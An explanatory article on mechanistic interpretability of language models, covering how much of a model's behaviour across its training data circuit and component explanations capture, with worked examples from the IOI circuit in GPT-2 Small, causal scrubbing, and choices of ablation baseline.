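# How much of a language model's behaviour on its training data mechanistic explanations cover

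## What it means to explain a model over all its training data

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained neural network, most often a language model, and try to work out what each internal part computes and how the parts combine to produce the network's outputs. Most published explanations concern one narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. But the same parts run on every text the model processes, and a part that copies names in one sentence may do something unrelated in a page of code. Explaining a model over all its training data means accounting for that other work too, and measuring how much of it the explanation captures.

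### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at every position, gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers often study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Pretraining runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, all set by this training.

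Nearly all large language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of looking at this architecture that much later work has taken over. At each position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector standing for the current token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a sum, leaving out a normalisation step. After the last of $L$ layers the stream is

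$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the two terms in the bracket are what layer $k$ adds. A final matrix turns $h_L$ into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to speak of the contribution of one part. The contributions are not independent of each other, though: each layer computes its own from whatever the earlier layers have already written.

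The $\mathrm{Attn}$ term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives an attention weight to the current token and each earlier one, reads information from the tokens with high weight, and writes it into the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads and writes. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

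The $\mathrm{MLP}$ term comes from a block of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron) that works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 of these. Because every part takes its input from the same stream and adds its output to it, we can multiply the output weights of an early part by the input weights of a later one. The product, called a virtual weight, gives the direct effect of the early part on the later one and doesn't depend on the text.

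### Features, superposition and circuits

The architecture defines a model's heads, neurons and weights, but the properties of text that the model represents need not correspond to these units. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input) that represents one such property, such as the current token being part of a date. A "component" is any head, neuron, feature or single weight that someone tries to explain as a unit.

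Many components are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things on different inputs. The usual account of this is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, by letting features share directions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the arithmetic for a toy model. Let feature $j$ have strength $a_j$ and a direction $v_j$ of length one, and let the activation $h$ be the sum of all the $a_j v_j$. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $i$ gives

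$$v_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature strength we want to measure, and everything after it is interference from other features. When there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so some interference remains. It stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once, so a model can pack rare features together with little interference. Researchers often try to separate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

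Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own. Whatever the cause, a correct description of one thing a component does can leave out most of what it does.

A circuit is a set of connected components that produce a given behaviour. The standard example is induction. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, many models predict B using two attention heads. One makes it possible to find the earlier A, and the other copies the token that followed it. Zhao states explicitly what circuit papers can leave implicit, that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples. An account of name copying on one family of prompts may not hold for factual questions or code, even where the same heads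 are active.

### Measuring what a component does

The basic experiment is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, running the model again on the same text, and comparing the predictions. The contribution can be set to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The choice matters because zero may be a value that the later layers never receive in ordinary operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value and not from the loss of the component. In *Copy Suppression*, a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the average. They also describe how ablation can understate a head's contribution, because some heads respond to the ablation of another head by imitating it, which reduces the measured damage.

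Researchers express the damage in two main ways. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. KL divergence ignores the true token and compares the two predicted distributions directly, $P$ from the intact model and $Q$ from the ablated one:

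$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The choice between loss and KL divergence matters because a head's effects on the loss can partly cancel over a large body of text, while its effects on KL divergence only accumulate. Suppose the intact model gives two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and ablating a head shifts this to 0.9 and 0.1. If the favoured token comes next, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, so ablation has improved the prediction. If the other token comes next, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30. The KL divergence is 0.51 in both cases, because it measures how much ablation changes the model's prediction, regardless of whether the change helps.

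### The training distribution in practice

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) divides the problem a language model has to solve into the training task, the training distribution, and the architecture. The training distribution is the full mix of text in pretraining. Nobody ablates a component on every token of that text, so in practice "all its training data" means a random sample. The sample often comes from a substitute dataset because many developers do not release their data.

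McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied four small models, using data that matched each model's training data to varying degrees. For two models trained on simple stories, they used the actual training corpus. For Pythia-70m, they used The Pile, which matches the training distribution but not the exact sequences the model was trained on. The fourth was a model of Python code whose training data is unreleased, so they used CodeParrot, a public Python dataset, as a proxy. To check the proxy, they compared the model's loss on CodeParrot (2.34) with its loss on the English stories (3.70) and French Wikipedia (4.50).

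That check rules out a large mismatch between the real data and the substitute, but it would not reveal smaller gaps, for example a style of code that is common in the real data and rare in the substitute. Random sampling can also miss rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of one million, and even if present it barely changes an average. In nearly every published result, "across the training distribution" therefore means "on average over ordinary text".

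### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's work on its training data that an explanation accounts for, and that share can be of three different things:

- inputs: of the places in the text where a component matters, the fraction at which the explanation holds;
- components: of all the heads (or neurons, features, weights) in the model, the fraction that have an explanation;
- effect: of the total change that ablating a component causes, the fraction that the explained behaviour accounts for.

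These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ablating one attention head of GPT-2 Small changes the predictions on 100 tokens in a sample of 1,000 and leaves the other 900 unchanged. Suppose also that the head has two unrelated roles, which are never active on the same token.

| | Tokens | Mean KL per token | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role A | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Role B | 80 | 0.0125 | 1.0 |
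| No effect | 900 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher explains role A perfectly but misses role B. The explanation covers 20 of the 100 inputs where the head matters, or 20%. It covers 4.0 of the 5.0 units of KL, or 80% of the head's effect. It also covers one of the model's 144 heads, or 0.7%, not counting neurons. A researcher who explained only role B would cover 80% of the inputs and 20% of the head's effect. All of these percentages are fair answers to the question of how much has been explained.

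These numbers also depend on where thresholds are set and whether small effects are treated as zero. Deciding which tokens matter requires a threshold. If only tokens with a KL above 0.05 count, role B is excluded and the account of role A covers 100% of the inputs. In a real model, the other 900 tokens are also unlikely to have a KL of exactly zero. If each had a KL of 0.001, they would add 0.9 to the total and lower the share of effect explained from 80% to 68%. The share of components explained also requires a cut-off, to decide whether a head with 80% of its effect explained counts as explained.

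Most attention heads appear to have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the ten dictionary features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 Small. These features were all related to one another for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The estimate is rough because it depends on which features the dictionary captured and on what counts as related. The paper also tests one head without relying on the dictionary. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits and to predict base64 strings at the end of web addresses, so the researchers built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 caused the largest change in loss on both datasets. *Successor Heads* (2023) documents another head with two roles, which helps to predict the next item in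 an ordered series and to complete acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (".

Like the invented head, the real head that McDougall and colleagues studied is lopsided. They ranked text completions by how much the head affected them, and the top 5% accounted for half of its loss-reducing effect. An explanation that held only on those completions would cover 5% of the inputs but half of the benefit.

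For attention, too, coverage depends on what one counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracks 1,000 token types in each of several models. Those types fill 64–68% of the positions in a sample of OpenWebText but receive only 18–42% of the attention. Part of that gap is an artefact, because heads put a lot of attention on the first position of a text whichever token is there, and no choice of token types could capture that attention.

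Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use "coverage" in another sense, for the share of text positions where a weight matters according to its description. "Firing rate" is a better name for this quantity, because a description that fires everywhere has a rate of 100% but gives no information about the weight.

### When, what and how

Explanations with equal scores can also differ in how much detail they give about a component. Some state only when it matters. For example, one weight in the Python model matters where the current token is "import" or "from". This can be tested, since ablating the weight should change the predictions at those tokens and nowhere else, but it doesn't specify what the weight does there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method identifies the inputs on which a weight is active but not what it then computes. A fuller explanation adds what the component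 does to the output, such as which tokens it makes less likely. The most detailed kind also traces that effect through the weights that produce it. A score of 80% is therefore a much weaker claim if the explanation covers only when a component matters than if it also covers how the component produces its effect.

Explaining when a mechanism is active can be harder than explaining what it does or how. McDougall and colleagues study an attention head that lowers a token's probability if earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. They trace how the head does this through its weights, but they say they cannot explain precisely when the mechanism switches on in different contexts, or how strongly.

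## Circuits found on single tasks and what they leave out

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Many later studies of single tasks also write prompts that isolate one behaviour, choose a number that measures it, then alter parts of the model and see how the number changes.

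### How the IOI circuit was built

The prompts come from 15 templates. A program fills each one with random names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from lists of 20 common words. Every filled-in word is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up word for word.

The measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject (here, Mary minus John). It averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must go to tokens other than the two names, and the logit difference does not measure that part of the prediction.

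Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the heads responsible. They pair each prompt with a partner that has three different names, so no repetition indicates which name is the answer. To test a head, they run the model on the original prompt but replace the head's output with its output on the partner prompt, only along the head's direct route to a chosen target. All other heads keep their original outputs up to that target. If the logit difference drops a lot, the head was sending the target information needed for the task. The first target is the model's output. The heads found in each round become the targets of the next, so the search moves backwards through the layers.

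It ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role on the IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about John to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from John |
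| Name mover | 3 | Attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The circuit includes no MLP neurons, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running normally throughout. Yet on this task, ablating every MLP block after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name's logit was on average higher than the correct name's.

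### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, all built on one quantity. Let $C(X)$ be the model's output on prompt $X$ when every head outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and let $f$ be the logit difference. Then

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_{\mathrm{IOI}}}\left[ f(C(X); X) \right]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{IOI}}$ is the distribution of prompts that the templates generate.

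Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit $C$ alone matches the performance of the whole model $M$. The gap, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, was 0.46, which means the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful and still miss half the mechanism, because if a model runs two redundant copies, either one passes the faithfulness test alone. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. There are far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what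 the circuit was missing.

The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if removing it changes the result after some set of other heads has already been removed. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the result by little more than 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was the weakest of these tests. A simpler circuit with half as many heads had a gap of about 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Only the completeness test favoured the full circuit, though the greedy search made both circuits fail about equally badly.

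Since $F$ is an average over template prompts, the results of all three tests apply only to those prompts. The ablation also depends on the templates. It replaces a head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template, which preserves whatever is constant across those prompts, including the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a head is outputting some name. The circuit doesn't have to compute any of this, so it explains only how the model picks between two names when the rest is already supplied.

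An average also hides rare cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors, using 60,000 IOI prompts on which the model makes 640 errors. A circuit that answered every prompt correctly would agree with the model 98.9% of the time and explain none of its mistakes. How often GPT-2 Small fails seems to depend on the set-up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI, far below the 99.3% reported elsewhere. The two studies may score answers differently, since the 99.3% only requires the model to rank the right name above the wrong one.

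The IOI circuit includes 18% of the heads and accounts for 87% of the effect on one score, at the last position of one family of sentences. This probably applies to only a tiny share of ordinary text. A researcher at Redwood Research, where most of the IOI team worked, wrote in a forum discussion that he had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText and that the exact IOI task seemed far from central to the dataset.

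### The same heads on other prompts

Wang and colleagues did test some of their attention heads on text that didn't follow the templates. They gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured where the heads attended. The two previous-token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending to the preceding token, and two of the induction heads were among the top five for induction. Two of the three duplicate-token heads also behaved as labelled, but the third did not. On OpenWebText, it mostly attended to the current token, but attended to an earlier copy when that token was a repeated name.

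These checks show where a head attends on text that no person would write, but they don't show what else the head does. Head 10.2, which also copies digits and predicts base64 strings, is one of the backup name movers, so the IOI templates could reveal only one of its three known roles. Similarly, Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions of names. McDougall and colleagues later studied one of the two, head 10.7, over the whole training distribution and found that its role extends far beyond names.

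Small changes to the prompt can produce behaviour that the circuit doesn't fully explain. The circuit finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. In a control where the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They had correctly predicted this effect from the circuit, but on the new prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not explain.

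*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) took this further by testing two prompt variants on which the circuit, as described, should fail. The circuit kept a high logit difference on both, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they do on the original prompts. The full model did much worse than the circuit. Because faithfulness means matching the model, the circuit was not faithful on these variants, and components outside it must contribute to the model's worse performance. If the 26 heads succeed where under the three-step algorithm they should fail, the algorithm is at best an incomplete description of them.

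Some newer work treats the choice of prompts as a variable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varies the prompts along several axes for both IOI and a second task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for particular prompts, using a set balanced over both name orders and 15 wordings. Several of those wordings are identical to the 2022 templates, so the prompts vary within the task but are still very different from ordinary text.

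### One head followed across training text

A more direct approach is to pick a component and look at everything it does. Researchers did this for head 1.4 of a small four-layer attention-only model. Earlier work on how this model completes Python docstrings had found that the head attended to the tokens just before the current one in some parts of a prompt and acted as an induction head in other parts.

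The study sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of attention. A row is the set of attention weights from one position to itself and all earlier positions. A row counted as classified only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attending to a few previous tokens. Inactive rows, in which the head attended to the markers at the start and end of a text, were the second largest group, and rows that fitted no category were the third. Another group mixed previous-token attention with induction.

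The unclassified share varied a lot with the current token. For two tokens that consist of a line break plus indentation, about 87% of the rows were unclassified. In many of the examples read, the head consistently attended from a line break to an earlier one with deeper indentation. These rows were unclassified because nobody had written a rule for that pattern yet.

To see whether these behaviours matter, the researchers wrote a set of code-like prompts for each of three of them. They then ablated the head's attention at the relevant position by forcing all of it onto the start marker.

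| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

All three of the head's jobs clearly matter on the prompts built to show them. An analyst who had studied only one of these prompt sets would have found a well-supported label for the head and missed the other two jobs. The study cannot show how the head's total effect divides among the three, because the frequencies come from training text but describe only where the head attends, while the effects come from hand-written templates like those used for the IOI circuit. The researchers also made little progress on how a single head implements all three jobs.

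Such a head might not be polysemantic. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes a component that does several things from one whose single job somebody has described badly, such as a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers but turns out to detect floppy ears. He made this point about induction heads, most of which he thinks are at least primarily induction heads. A better description could conceivably unite some of head 1.4's behaviours, but nobody has produced one.

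### Heads that matter in one kind of text

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, compared whole sets of heads across different kinds of text. They avoided patching, partly because it needs a partner prompt for every example and ordinary text doesn't come with one. Their method uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If $y$ is the sum of the vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, a vector counts as important when it lies close to the total:

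$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\right)$$

Dividing each proximity by the sum of all of them gives shares that add up to one. This takes a single run of the model and works on any text. It measures how much of the stream a head supplies but doesn't test what happens when the head is removed.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, Ferrando and Voita's method recovered most of the known circuit. It also found several attention heads that are not in the circuit but were active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for the three-name prompts. The circuit omits them because the model uses them on both kinds of prompt, and patching detects only what differs between the two.

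The choice of partner prompt can change which heads appear important. In the "greater-than" task, a model reads that something lasted from, for example, 1732 to 17__ and has to continue with a number larger than 32. The original study of this task used partner prompts with a first year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for those prompts as for the originals, which makes sense, because the continuation must still be larger than 01. The greater-than heads were less important for partner prompts with a first year ending in 00.

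They then ran Llama 2-7B, a model from Meta, on 1,000 sentences from each of several sources: general web text (the C4 dataset), four languages, Python and other code, and simple arithmetic. Some heads that attend to the previous token were important nearly everywhere, but other heads were specialised. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on C4, and different heads mattered for addition, code and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but each had a few that were not active for the other.

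An analyst trying to explain a model over all its training data might never reach the addition heads if they started with the highest-scoring heads, because the addition heads would rank near the bottom in an average over web text. But if a head does little outside arithmetic, an explanation of it based on arithmetic prompts might be nearly complete.

Olah had a less encouraging experience with arithmetic. In a forum comment, he recalled that in Anthropic's early days he had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He immediately found patterns and partial explanations. When he went back to the full training distribution, the explanation no longer held, because the components he had identified also did other things, often as their main function. He called the investigation very casual and gave no numbers, so it is an anecdote, and it may not conflict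 with the Llama result, since the models and methods differ. He was worried less that his account had been incomplete than that it had been misleading about what the components were for.

### What narrow tasks make possible

Olah also granted that narrow distributions let researchers make a lot of progress on understanding of that kind. The IOI work shows why. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers: which name to avoid, or which position. With templates they could separate the two, by substituting outputs from prompts that kept the positions and changed the names, or swapped the positions and kept the names. The results fitted a simple sum,

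$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\mathrm{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\mathrm{tok}}$$

where $s_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. It is hard to see how anyone could run this experiment on random web text, where no sentence has a twin that differs in exactly one respect.

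Researchers who want precision could instead train a small model on the narrow task and explain that model. Olah said he might prefer this, because a toy model has no other circuits superimposed on the one under study. But a one-layer transformer with only two heads can solve a symbolic version of IOI perfectly when trained on it from scratch, whereas GPT-2 Small's circuit has 26 heads. Everything else GPT-2 Small has to do presumably shapes that circuit, and researchers would never have found the backup heads by studying a toy model.

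The better defence of studying narrow tasks is that models may reuse the same parts across tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) warn that if a model handled every task in its own way, a circuit for each would leave us no better off than having the model itself. They tested whether GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, reuses parts between IOI and a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

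Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to select what to copy. In IOI the repetition steers the mover heads' attention away from certain words, whereas in Colored Objects three "content gatherer" heads direct that attention to the relevant words. When Merullo and colleagues blocked those three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

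The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention on the Colored Objects task. The inhibition heads from IOI are also active there, but they don't help because they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the IOI one, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit, so the researchers had used an account based on one set of templates to repair the model on another.

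It is unclear how far this overlap extends to other tasks. Both tasks studied amount to copying one of a few candidates from the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues chose them because they expected a common mechanism. The 78% figure also depends on their decision to keep only the top 2% of heads at each stage, and they say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. They report that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

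*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this line of work and warns against assuming that a circuit will, or won't, carry over to a new setting. In its own experiments, heads selected on symbolic prompts still had some of the intended effect on a natural-language version of the task. Both versions ask for a yes or no, so the shared heads may be combining the evidence or only turning a finished judgement into an answer.

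## Scoring how much of a component's effect an explanation preserves

The faithfulness test for the IOI circuit kept 26 heads, ablated the rest, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. The same idea works for a single component on ordinary text, but ordinary text doesn't supply a pair of names whose logits can be compared, so the score has to use the model's whole prediction or its loss.

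The usual recipe has four steps:

1. State the explanation precisely enough for a program to apply it.
2. Build a replacement that keeps only what the explanation says matters about the component, and ablate everything else it does.
3. Run three versions of the model on the same broad sample of text: the intact model, the model with the replacement, and the model with the component fully ablated.
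4. Compare the damage done by the replacement with the damage done by full ablation.

With KL divergence as the measure of damage, the score is

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{expl}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{abl}}}$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{expl}}$ is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions to those of the model with the replacement, averaged over the sample, and $\overline{D}_{\text{abl}}$ is the same average for full ablation. A replacement that changes nothing scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as removing the component scores 0%. This is the formula by which McDougall and colleagues credit copy suppression with 76.9% of the effect of head 10.7. The version for loss is

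$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Both scores can be negative if the replacement does more damage than full ablation, and loss recovered can exceed 100% if the replacement predicts the text better than the original, so neither score is a true fraction. Neither score measures how specific an explanation is. For example, "Everything this head does matters" rules out no part of the head's behaviour, so step 2 removes nothing and the score is 100%.

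### Causal scrubbing

The recipe doesn't specify how to turn an explanation into a replacement. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a general procedure in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They define a hypothesis as a graph of the model's actual computation, a smaller graph of what the researcher thinks the model computes, and a mapping from each node of the small graph to a node of the large one. Under the hypothesis, anything in the large graph without a counterpart in the small one is unimportant.

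Their toy example is a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and another part, C, are supposed not to matter. Under the hypothesis, A's activation on the input (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7), because both first numbers are above 3. B's activation can't be replaced this way, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

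The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each important input to the current node, pick a random example that agrees with the reference on the value the hypothesis assigns to that input. Compute the activation for that example by applying the same procedure further back.
3. For the unimportant inputs to the node, pick one random example and take all their activations from it.
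4. Compute the node from this mixture. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the resulting loss.

A single prediction can therefore combine activations from many different texts. For a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, testing the most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Scores tend to fall as hypotheses become more detailed, because each added claim permits more swaps. Two hypotheses that each specified part of the parenthesis mechanism scored 88% and 84%, and one that specified both parts scored 72%.

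The procedure can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so a hypothesis that names the wrong one passes. It also needs examples to swap in, and some properties are so specific that only one text in a web corpus has them. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Induction heads on web text

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the standard account of induction on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers listed the tokens after which induction tends to improve on predictions from the current token alone, and counted only positions in OpenWebText where the current token was on that list. They did not check whether induction helped at each particular position.

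The model's loss on these positions was 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213, and this difference of 0.053 is the effect to be explained.

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. It then copies a value from the positions it attends to. In the standard account, the query and the value each come directly from the token at their own position, and the key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The researchers scored these three claims separately and then together.

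| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average attention of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads untouched for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat three heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
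| 5. As 4, with two kinds of attention for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The third refinement scored highest, but the researchers were not satisfied with it because a hypothesis that leaves four heads untouched explains little about what they do. The fourth scored five points lower but included a definite claim about these heads. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token, and in the first layer attending to a copy gives the same output as attending to the token itself. The fifth refinement came from examining where the previous-token head attends to something other than the previous token. After a curly apostrophe, which this model splits into two tokens, the head attends to the word before the apostrophe.

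In every row, the joint score is within about two points of the product of the three separate scores. Three claims that each score reasonably well can therefore make a poor explanation together, which is a discouraging sign for efforts to explain a large model one part at a time.

The final 89% is also a share of the effect of only two heads, measured on positions chosen to suit induction. According to the post, scoring on all tokens lowers the loss recovered, and the heads probably do other things as well.

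### The choice of baseline

Both formulas divide by the damage from removing the component, and that damage depends on what takes the component's place. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and 3.2 with an explained replacement. If zero ablation raises the loss to 8.0, the replacement recovers

$$\frac{8.0 - 3.2}{8.0 - 3.0} = 96\%$$

If mean ablation raises the loss only to 3.5, the same replacement recovers

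$$\frac{3.5 - 3.2}{3.5 - 3.0} = 60\%$$

The explanation and its remaining error of 0.2 are the same in both cases.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why baselines differ so much. They separate the damage from losing information about the current input (deletion) from the damage done by the substituted value itself (spoofing), which can make the input look like a different one or contradict information from other components. They argue that only deletion measures how important a component is. To reduce spoofing they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

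$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[ \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big) \right]$$

Here $M(X, a)$ is the model's prediction on input $X$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between that prediction and the intact prediction $M(X)$. No ablation method that ignores the input can give a smaller average distance than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, and ablation with values from random inputs gives the average of the distances for many constants.

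On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Li and Janson found that for the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If zero ablation of such a component does damage of 1.0, optimal ablation does 0.111. An explanation that leaves damage of 0.1 would then score 90% against zero ablation and 10% against optimal ablation. In practice the gap should be smaller, because researchers normally use the same kind of ablation for the unexplained part of the component, and a less damaging kind would also reduce the damage left over.

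Redwood Research prefers resampling. It argues that "this component doesn't matter" means the component carries no relevant information about the input, and that substituting its value from another random input tests exactly that while keeping its normal range of values. Zero and mean ablation also remove the variation in the component's values, and the mean may be a value the component never takes. But by Li and Janson's standard, substituting a value from another input is clearly spoofing.

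Both sides are partly right, because the score depends on two ablations. Ablating the unexplained part more harshly makes the test stricter, while ablating the whole component more harshly raises the score. Some studies therefore repeat their tests with a second ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reruns its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

### Pretraining compute recovered

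Zero ablation is especially generous when the explained part is the whole residual stream, since without it the model loses nearly everything it has computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, propose a measure without an ablation baseline. They ask how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model as good as the one with the explained replacement. If $L(C)$ is the loss after training with compute $C$, the score is

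$$\frac{C_{\text{expl}}}{C_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{where } L(C_{\text{expl}}) = L_{\text{expl}}$$

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the loss it has with the explanation substituted for the component. This score can differ greatly from loss recovered. One dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation but 10% on pretraining compute recovered.

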